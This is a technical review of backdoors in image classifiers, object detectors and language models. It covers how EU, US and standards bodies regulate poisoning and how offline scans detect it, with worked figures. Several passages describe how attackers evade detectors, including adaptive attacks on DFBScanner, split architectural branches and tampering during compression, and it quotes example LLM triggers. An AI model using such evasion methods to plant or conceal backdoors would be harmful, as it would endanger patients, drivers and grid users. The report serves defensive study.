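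The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning as a threat and recommends that manufacturers explain how they control such risks. It sets no minimum detection rate for backdoors. Unlike the draft, a separate US law in force since 2023 is binding. It requires manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for handling security vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The law does not mention backdoors in a model's weights.

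Once a device is on sale, the FDA expects its maker to monitor how well it performs. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the aim is to find problems such as drift, a gradual change in patients or equipment that makes a model less accurate. Drift monitoring is poorly suited to finding a backdoor. Suppose a hospital's model misreads 500 of the 10,000 scans it reads each month. If an attacker puts the trigger on five scans, the total rises to about 505. Chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 22 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase, even though all five patients might receive a wrong result.

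An attacker can also insert a backdoor when a model is updated. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how manufacturers can get planned changes approved in advance. Once the plan sets out which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them, the manufacturer can retrain the model on new data without submitting a new application each time. If the plan contains no backdoor scan, a retrained model can reach hospitals without one, so the time to add the scan is when the manufacturer writes the plan.

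### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in listed fields must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into certain regulated products, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

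Neither date applies directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own sector laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws, and EASA's proposal is part of that process.

Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

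Under this wording, an employee who is allowed to change the training data may not count as an unauthorised third party, though other parts of the Act, such as those on risk management and data quality, still apply. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves unclear how much work is required. *AI contracts*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the Act does little to explain the attacks it names or to indicate which measures would be appropriate.

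CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting *prEN 18282*, a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that should fill in the technical detail of Article 15. Providers will not have to follow it, but if the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that products that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

The draft defines model poisoning more broadly than the Act does, to include manipulation of a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components. A note lists backdoors as one possible result. Together with the draft's definition of data poisoning, this covers all three routes for a backdoor to enter a model. The draft treats malicious code that runs when somebody loads a model file as a separate attack, so a malware scan would not count as a check for poisoning.

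Its clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning each have separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning. A later chapter has one clause on "poisoning resistance testing" and another on acceptance criteria. Each is less than a page long, which is enough to require a test and a pass criterion but hardly enough to give a procedure and a threshold for every kind of model, from those used in medical scanners to those used in power-grid controllers.

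If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the CEN and CENELEC draft also lets the provider use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no set of measures can remove every cybersecurity risk, and it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A provider could therefore comply with the standard and still sell a model that contains a backdoor.

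According to DIN (2026), the German standards body, the draft was open for public comment in Germany until 15 July 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI Act standards to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation would then be left for the next version, so the clause on poisoning tests could appear unchanged in the first edition even if a reviewer had objected that it was too weak.

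Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, actively collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. It sets no detection rate for triggered inputs. A monitoring plan that tracks only average accuracy would have the same weakness as the hospital's drift monitoring.

Investigators who suspect a backdoor need the input that caused the failure. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), another draft standard, has clauses on recording events for monitoring after sale. But the Act expressly requires records of input data only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. A hospital or power company that wants to investigate a suspected trigger should therefore specify in its contract which inputs the system keeps and for how long.

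### Critical infrastructure

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists critical infrastructure among the systems that must meet the Act's high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. Articles 15 and 72 will then apply to these systems directly, eight months before they apply to medical devices.

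Until then, the EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, but it does not mention poisoned models. An operator that buys a forecasting model for a control room could meet this duty by asking the supplier about its security practices, without anyone examining the model.

The most specific official advice is voluntary. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, and test and govern any system they adopt. They also advise that people remain responsible for safety and that the plant be able to keep running or shut down safely if the AI fails. An earlier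 guide from several of the same agencies, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), discusses maliciously modified training data and recommends that organisations track where their data comes from.

This advice is more useful to an operator than its legal status suggests. A plant that can run safely without the model is protected from some backdoors that no scan would find. But the fallback helps only once somebody realises that the model is wrong, and neither guide sets a standard for how reliably the plant must detect that.

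### Who sets the pass mark

The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Before deployment | In operation | Names poisoning? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars, safety) | Assurance argument; evidence against unintended functionality | Field data; periodic re-evaluation | Not in its scope or headings | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (cars, security) | Threat analysis and security controls | Risk management over the vehicle's life | No | Voluntary |
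| UN Regulation 155 (cars, security) | Certified management system; risk assessment and tests | Monitoring, response and yearly reports | Not for training data | Binding in the EU and other countries that apply it |
| EASA's AI proposals | Evidence on data, performance and robustness | Monitoring for threats and unexpected behaviour | Indirectly, as a response to the AI Act | Not yet in force |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Development and assurance process | Not yet settled | Separate security report planned | Unpublished; voluntary |
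| Part-IS (aviation security) | Information-security management | Continuing risk management | No | Binding in the EU |
| FDA draft guidance (medical devices) | Validation and security evidence | Performance monitoring | Yes, data poisoning | Not binding |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Appropriate measures against attacks | Lifetime performance monitoring | Yes, data and model poisoning | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
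| prEN 18282 (supports the AI Act) | Poisoning tests and acceptance criteria | Detection and response measures | Yes, including backdoors | Draft; voluntary |
| US-led guidance (critical infrastructure) | Testing and governance; records of data sources | Human oversight and a safe fallback | Yes, poisoned data | Voluntary |

None of the documents in force requires developers to use a specific test for backdoors, though technical reports list possible defences. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report*, from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, divides defences against backdoor attacks into those that improve the model and those that can be used with any model. It leaves developers to choose among them and justify their choice.

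Regulators have reasonable grounds for not setting a required detection rate yet. A detection rate is meaningful only for a stated set of attacks and models. Suppose a regulator required scans to catch 95% of backdoored models in a public test set built from ten known attacks. Developers would tune their scans to those ten, and an attacker would use a different one. The regulator would also have to limit false positives. The National Academies note that methods for mathematically proving a model robust cover only narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on tests for now.

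The drawback is that developers choose the evidence they are judged on. One manufacturer may scan its model with three methods and report the error rates of each. Another may present high accuracy on clean images as its evidence that the model has no unintended functionality. Both have written an assurance argument, and an assessor who knows little about backdoors may accept either.

Regulators could reduce this problem without choosing a pass mark by requiring every developer to state which attacks it considered, which scans it ran, and the true and false positive rates of those scans on models of the same design. Assessors could then compare applications and reject any that contained no scan. The requirement would be practical now because researchers know how to measure both rates, although many publish only the true positive rate. A fixed threshold would be easier to justify once several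 developers had reported results on the same kinds of model.

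## Offline validation by inspecting data, files and weights

A buyer can look for evidence of a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The buyer first checks the model's origin, because the delivered files are enough to begin. The buyer then inspects the training data, if the supplier provides them, followed by the architecture and the weights. A backdoor can enter through any of these three, and no single check covers them all.

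### Signatures and component lists

To sign a model, the publisher computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The buyer hashes the delivered files and checks the signature. Many publishers use Sigstore, a free signing service that removes the need to guard a long-lived key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs, and leaves a record in a public log.

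Checking a model's signature takes little computation, since each file only has to be read once, but someone has to run the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. The signature must also cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs only the weights and leaves templates and settings files unsigned. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents that attack.

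A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since signing but, like a matching fingerprint, does not show that they were clean to begin with.

Component lists record what went into a product, so if a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good lists can find every model trained on it. But a list is only as reliable as the supplier who wrote it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way yet to tie a statement about training data cryptographically to the resulting model. The buyer therefore has to trust the supplier's claim about which images a model was trained on, even if the supplier has signed it.

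Developers often compress a model to fit on a small computer by storing each weight in fewer bits, a step called quantization. This creates another gap in validation because the compressed file has a different hash from the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression from the published information and get exactly the same file. None recorded enough information to do this, because none stated the compiler and processor settings in full.

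Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four collections of compressed models and rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. Without such a rebuild, a third party can plant a backdoor while compressing a model and still give the result a valid signature.

A carmaker that compresses a camera model for the vehicle's chip can avoid this problem by recording the compiler, its settings and any calibration data. A separate team can then rebuild the file and compare hashes. The comparison will catch tampering during compression, but the rebuild will reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

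### Looking for poisoned training data

Two methods from 2018 remain the usual starting points for inspecting a training set. Both use activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input. Suppose an attacker has added images of stop signs with stickers on them, labelled as speed-limit signs, to the training set. The trained network gives these images the same label as real speed-limit signs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues observed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that the network recognises real examples by the features of the target class (speed-limit signs), and poisoned ones by the features of the source class (stop signs) plus the trigger (the sticker). The activations for images with that label therefore tend to form two groups.

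Activation clustering looks for the two groups directly:

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of a late layer.
3. Take the examples with one label and reduce each one's activations to a few numbers.
4. Split them into two groups with k-means, a procedure that assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
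5. Flag the smaller group if it is small enough to be suspicious, then repeat for the next label.

The last step needs a cut-off because k-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out.

The other method, spectral signatures, gives every example a score. Let *aᵢ* be the list of activations for example *i*, *ā* the average over all examples with the same label, and *v* the direction in which those activations vary most (the top singular vector of the centred activations). The outlier score is

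*sᵢ* = ((*aᵢ* − *ā*) · *v*)²

The score is the squared distance of the example from its class average, measured along *v*. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) explains that this works on activations and not on raw pixels because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies the trigger's signal.

Suppose a class has 100 images, 10 of them poisoned, and that along the direction *v* the clean images sit at 0 and the poisoned ones at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and each poisoned image scores (10 − 1)² = 81. Removing the 10 images with the highest scores leaves only clean images.

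*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a bright square in one corner. Clustering flagged the smaller group in a class only if it made up 35% or less of that class. The third column below is calculated from the class sizes.

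| Data | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral signatures, ROC-AUC | Clustering, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

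Both methods failed in the last row, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Clustering probably failed because the poisoned images made up half the class, too large a group to fall below its cut-off. Tamang gives this explanation but did not confirm it, and does not explain why spectral signatures failed. The formula may explain that second failure. If 50 of the 100 images in the example are poisoned, the average moves to 5 and every image scores 25, so the score cannot separate clean images from poisoned ones. The table is consistent with this, since ROC-AUC falls in both datasets as the poisoned share of the class grows.

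An examiner could have caught that attack by counting the training images in each class, because the target class had 10,000 and each CIFAR-10 class should have 5,000. Counting is less useful for a fleet's own road images, where nobody knows in advance how many speed-limit signs there should be.

The number of false alarms varied widely between training runs. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three, and Tamang could not explain why. A developer who trains and scans only once would not know whether that run was one that produces false alarms.

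Attacks more careful than Tamang's bright square are harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method should have flagged 135 images, enough to include every poisoned one, and its users told it which class to examine. Yet for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues confirmed that clean and poisoned activations separate in a wide range of published attacks, then built attacks in which they don't separate. A clean result is therefore fair evidence that a careless attacker hasn't planted a backdoor, but weak evidence that an attacker who knows this research hasn't.

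The examiner needs the whole training set, its labels and access to the model's activations. Small images require only modest computation, but one standard routine ran out of memory on Tamang's CIFAR-10 activations, and a carmaker's dataset is far larger. Neither method can find a backdoor that someone added by editing the weights or architecture after training, because the training data then contain nothing unusual.

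### Comparing the architecture with a trusted copy

A model file describes a computation graph, which consists of the operations an input passes through and the connections between them. An architectural backdoor adds components to this graph, such as a branch that produces zero until the trigger appears and then overrides the model's output. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) recommend automatically comparing the exported graph with the intended design and looking for extra layers, shortcuts from input to output and non-standard operations.

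Comparing the model file with a trusted specification requires no data and little computation. People shouldn't do it by eye, because in a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch.

Inspecting the architecture for backdoors is worthwhile even if the buyer plans to retrain the model. In another experiment in the same survey, researchers wiped all the weights of a backdoored network and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2%.

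Reese and colleagues consider the check relatively straightforward, since most models use well-known published designs and a supplier would have to justify any departure. For that reason the TrojAI programme did not study architectural backdoors further, so its detection results don't apply to them. Childress and colleagues are less confident. An attacker can spread the hidden logic over several layers so that no single piece looks out of place. A tampered compiler can also add a branch when it translates the model for a particular chip, after the reviewers have approved the source. The examiner should therefore compare the compiled file that will run, although it is harder to read than the original because the compiler has rearranged it.

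A difference between a model's graph and its specification doesn't prove an attack. Guardian, a commercial scanner, has labelled a public model named SoccerTwos as containing an architectural backdoor, but according to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has shown that such flagged branches can be triggered. If an attacker changed only the weights, the graph will still match the specification.

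### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for traces of a backdoor without running the model. A program summarises each layer's weights with numbers such as their minimum, maximum, mean and spread, the overall magnitude of the weight matrix, and its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches an input in different directions.

No single value of these statistics shows that a model has a backdoor. Defenders therefore train many models of the same design, plant backdoors in some of them, and fit a classifier to recognise the combinations of values associated with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report this kind of analysis on TrojAI rounds that gave researchers between 120 and 288 labelled models to learn from. Building such a collection takes most of the effort. Once trained, the classifier can screen a new model quickly, without any input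 data.

How well weight analysis detects backdoors depends heavily on the task. One set of weight statistics reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on game-playing agents but only 0.75 on object detectors, which are the more relevant case for carmakers. This is partly due to network size. A large network with an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, and a backdoor can spread thinly across them, whereas the changes stand out in a small network that needs all its capacity for its main task.

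If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the examiner can subtract the public weights and study only the difference. This comparison isn't possible for a model trained from scratch. Compression can change the weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor, so the examiner should compress the reference models in the same way as the model under test.

Weight analysis estimates the probability that a model contains a backdoor, but it doesn't produce a trigger to show the supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest using it for quick screening, then confirming suspicious cases with trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

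### Why neuron order matters

A classifier that reads raw weights can go wrong because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one neuron responds to red edges and its neighbour to white lettering. If they swap places, along with their connections to the next layer, the network computes exactly the same outputs. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings. The ordering will almost never match between two models trained from different random starting weights, so the 4,000th weight in one does not correspond to the 4,000th weight in the other. An attacker can also reorder the neurons on purpose.

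One remedy is tensor sorting, which orders each layer's weights by size before comparing models. The table gives ROC-AUC for a simple linear classifier with and without sorting.

| Task and network | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
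| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights made the classifier work on models trained from random weights, but worsened its performance on fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned copies of the same model keep their neurons in the same order, so a weight's position carries useful information that sorting removes. An examiner therefore has to know how the supplier trained the model before deciding whether to sort the weights.

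The other remedy is a classifier whose answer cannot depend on order. For a list of weights *x₁*, *x₂*, *x₃*, any such function can be written, up to squared terms, as

*f* = *a* + *b* Σ*xᵢ* + *c* Σ*xᵢ*² + *d* (Σ*xᵢ*)²

The weights 2, 5 and 1 have a sum of 8 and a sum of squares of 30 in any order. The function also has only 4 coefficients to learn, compared with 13 for one that treats every position separately, so it needs fewer example models. A team at the research institute SRI built neural networks on this principle. On models that detect malicious PDF files, the team's network scored 0.80 when given raw weights and 0.67 when given histograms of them. But the network needs a lot of memory, and ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The team's order-independent methods also often did not score highest.

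### The detector that reads only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier turns the network's internal features into one score per class. For class *i* the score is

*zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *f(x)* + *bᵢ*

where *f(x)* is the list of features, *wᵢ* the class's weights and *bᵢ* a constant called the bias. The class with the highest score wins. A backdoor has to make the target class win for any input that carries the trigger, whatever else the image shows, and training often achieves this by enlarging the target's weights or its bias.

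An earlier method added up each class's weights and tested whether the largest sum was an outlier. If five classes have sums of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, the gap between the two largest sums is 7 and the full range is 10, so the test statistic is 7/10, or 0.7. The test misses a backdoor that works mainly through the bias, or one that changes the shape of the weight distribution without changing its average.

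*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* introduced DFBScanner in May 2026. The scanner widens the search to 62 measures of the last layer, including averages, spreads, vector lengths, biases and the angles between classes. Its developers select the measures that work best for each network design and dataset. The scanner combines these into one anomaly score per class, then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the two differ too much, it reports a backdoor and identifies the highest-scoring class as the target.

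DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 2 of 210 clean ones (0.95%). On the same models, the older test detected 64.1% and wrongly flagged 11.4%. A DFBScanner scan took about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner's detection rate was still 97.2%, but its false positive rate rose to 4.2% (16 models). The paper's abstract gives the 0.95% figure. For traffic-sign classifiers in the larger set, the detection rate was 98.4% and the false positive rate was 0.7%.

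The scanner needs other models but no images. Its developers trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measures and set the thresholds. They also tested it without this collection by mixing a few backdoored models into a batch of clean ones and looking for outliers. It found 17 of 18 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and raised no false alarms on 150 clean ones. Looking for outliers would suit a platform that hosts many similar models, but it is little help to a hospital that buys only one.

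The scanner missed more backdoors in some network designs, even when attackers did not try to evade it. On CIFAR-10 the true positive rate fell to 80% for VGG16 and 66% for a small six-layer network, probably because both have several final layers over which the anomaly can spread. Attackers who knew how the scanner worked could lower the rate much further. One approach cut it to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on traffic signs, and another cut it to 12% and 2.5%. The more effective approach also lowered the attack success rate by 8 or 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 or 3. A buyer is unlikely to notice such a loss without a backdoor-free version of the model for comparison.

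The experiments cover only models that give one label per image, so a carmaker can't carry the figures over to an object detector.

DFBScanner is also fast enough to use against an attacker who alters the weights of a running model. It caught all 40 backdoors planted this way, each in a fraction of a millisecond, and it runs in about 5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Rehashing the weights in memory would catch the same change without a learned threshold, but it would have to read the whole model, while the scanner reads only one layer.

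### Adapters for language models

Companies often customise a large language model with an adapter, a small file of weight changes that leaves the original model untouched. The most common type, LoRA, stores each change as the product of two thin matrices. Because the adapter contains only the changes, an examiner can inspect them without subtracting the base model's weights from the customised model's.

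Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four matrices in a LoRA adapter and fed the 20 numbers to a simple classifier. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in a few strong directions, because it teaches the model one narrow response. For each of three model families, they trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each, all of which it classified correctly.

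The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters, but by the rule of three its false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. The same bound applies to its rate of missed backdoors. The test was also easy, because the backdoored adapters used the same two triggers in training and testing, a rare word fragment and the phrase "Important update:", and no attacker tried to evade detection. Each model family needed its own classifier.

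*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, on adapters for a different model, where simple measures of the size of the weight changes were enough. In the experiments of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, overall size was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.6 when used alone. Each detector may have learned patterns specific to one training recipe, so a buyer should test it on adapters made by someone else before relying on it.

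## Offline validation by searching for the trigger

If weight analysis suggests a backdoor, examiners can follow up with trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that activates it. The search requires the model and some clean inputs, but no knowledge of what the attacker chose. An examiner who finds such a pattern for a traffic-sign classifier can print it, stick it on a sign and demonstrate the backdoor to the supplier. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes much more computing than weight analysis.

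### The smallest pattern that changes the label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean classifier classify every other sign as a speed-limit sign takes large changes to the images, whereas a backdoored classifier does so when the sticker is added. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class can therefore be no bigger than the trigger, which attackers usually keep small to avoid notice.

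The search describes a possible trigger by a pattern *d*, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Adding the trigger to a clean image *x* gives

*x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *d*

For each class *t*, a program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average *loss*(*f(x′)*, *t*) + *λ* × |*m*|

The average is over the clean images. The loss is small when the model labels the altered image as *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of all values in the mask, and the number *λ* sets the penalty for a large mask. Without this penalty, the program could replace the whole image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, which any good model would label as one.

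The program calculates how a slight change to each value in the mask and pattern would affect the total, adjusts the values accordingly and repeats. It does this for every class in turn, so a model with ten classes yields ten masks. Suppose their sizes are 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 20. The last mask looks too small, and an outlier index measures how unusual it is:

1. The median size is 100.
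2. The distances from the median are 5, 2, 2, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 80. Their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5.
3. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4826 gives 5.19. For values that follow a bell curve, this constant makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation.
4. The index of the last class is 80 / 5.19, or about 15.

The usual threshold is 2, so the examiner would report a backdoor with the last class as its target. Medians suit this calculation because one extreme mask hardly changes them.

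*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) overstates the evidence in saying that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. About 95% of the values on a bell curve lie within two standard deviations of the middle, but the scan checks every class and reports the most extreme one. If the mask sizes of a clean model with ten classes followed a bell curve, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the median about 21% of the time. With 43 classes, as in a widely used set of German traffic signs, the figure would be about 63%. An examiner should therefore set the threshold by scanning clean models of the same design.

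The index also doesn't work for a model with only two classes, such as one that labels a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the sizes are. The examiner has to compare the masks with those from clean models instead.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has left most classes alone, since otherwise the median wouldn't represent clean classes. Their basic search also assumes that the trigger works on images from every other class. An attacker who only wants cars to ignore stop signs may build a backdoor that works only on images of stop signs. To find it, the examiner has to search each pair of original and target class separately, which means 90 searches instead of 10 for a model with ten classes.

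A hazard analysis can reduce the number of searches. If the hazard is an ignored stop sign, the examiner can start from stop signs alone and run nine searches. Some pairs of signs look alike, so a small mask is not always evidence of a backdoor. Even in a clean model, changing a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign takes only a few pixels.

The recovered pattern may be smaller than the attacker's trigger or look somewhat different, since the program searches for the smallest pattern that works. It is still useful evidence, because anyone can add it to new images and measure how often the label changes.

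### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse is best at finding small patches because it penalises large masks. But a trigger can also be a photo filter that shifts the colours of the whole image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that earlier inversion methods assumed the trigger was a fixed pattern in the image and failed to detect models whose trigger was a change of style.

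Later methods search for other kinds of trigger by changing the quantity the program minimises. But *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a search effective against one attack may fail against another, so an examiner who doesn't know the type of trigger has to run several searches. Each extra search adds computing time and another chance of a false alarm.

Some models are so easy to influence that the search succeeds for every class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tried Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after a lightweight form of customisation called prompt tuning. In the clean model, the recovered pattern for the class under test worked on 99.6% of images. In models with four different backdoors, the pattern for the target class worked on 99.3% to 99.5%. The pattern's success rate therefore could not be used to tell which models had a backdoor.

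### Object detectors

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that object detectors have separate branches for labelling and locating objects, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes the space of possible outputs far larger. The search also needs a different goal for each hazard. To find a backdoor that mislabels stop signs, the program looks for a pattern that changes the label on the sign's box, whereas to find one that makes stop signs disappear, it looks for a pattern that removes the box.

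ODSCAN, a scan for object detectors, searches for a trigger for each pair of victim and target classes. Reese and colleagues report that it reaches 94% accuracy on 594 models and takes a few hundred seconds per scan. The scan needs the model's weights and also training data, which a supplier may not hand over.

ODSCAN did much worse on backdoors that affect the whole scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested ODSCAN on these backdoors, and ODSCAN labelled every model clean. A backdoor that hides all objects from the detector has no particular victim class, and one that makes it report phantom objects throughout the image has no particular target class, so the scan had no pair to find. ODSCAN also assumes that the trigger is a patch of one solid colour. It found nothing useful when the trigger was a chessboard pattern, even after the testers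 raised the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100.

A carmaker could use ODSCAN to look for a patch that makes a model misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs, but would need another method to find a backdoor that stops the model from detecting any objects.

### Why text needs a different search

A program searching for a trigger in an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by small amounts, so the program has to try whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible triggers of two tokens and 3 × 10²² of five.

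Many words also look like triggers because they legitimately affect the label. Adding "terrible" to a film review, for example, will push almost any classifier towards a negative label. The examiner has to exclude such words before the search, and in a specialised field it may be hard to list them all.

For a language model, the examiner doesn't know the target output either, and can't try every possible one as they could try every class of a traffic-sign model. A response of only seven tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possibilities.

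In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this by adapting existing programs to search for the trigger and the response together. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter language model and ran four of these programs on it. All four settled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and response would have given 0.1. The programs kept changing the trigger to fit the next word of the response and losing the words they had already found.

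### BAIT: searching for the response

BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger, an approach called target inversion. It relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the poisoned examples all end with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to continue the sentence once it has begun. Hardly any clean examples contain "We have kidnapped", so a model given those words tends to finish the attacker's sentence even without the trigger.

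Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit for this effect. Let *α* be the average probability that the model gives to the complete response on triggered training examples, and *m* the number of tokens in the response. For realistic values, their limit on the probability of token number *t*, given the correct earlier tokens, comes to roughly

*α*^((*t* + 1)/*m*)

If *α* is 0.8 and *m* is 10, the probability of the last token is at least 0.8^1.1, or 0.78. Any token with a probability above one half is the model's top choice, so an examiner who knows the first token of the response can recover the rest by always taking the most likely next token. The derivation assumes that the trigger and response occur only in the poisoned data and that the model has learned every token of the response about equally well. In real models, the probability may fall below this lower limit when these assumptions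 don't hold.

BAIT works through the vocabulary as follows:

1. It takes one token as the possible start of the response and places it after each of 20 harmless prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. It measures the entropy of these averages, a number that is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. Above 1.0, it gives up on this starting token. Below 0.5, it accepts the likeliest next token. In between, it tries the top five and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction a step later.
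4. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends the response.
5. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a Q-score. If the highest Q-score for any starting token exceeds 0.9, it reports a backdoor.

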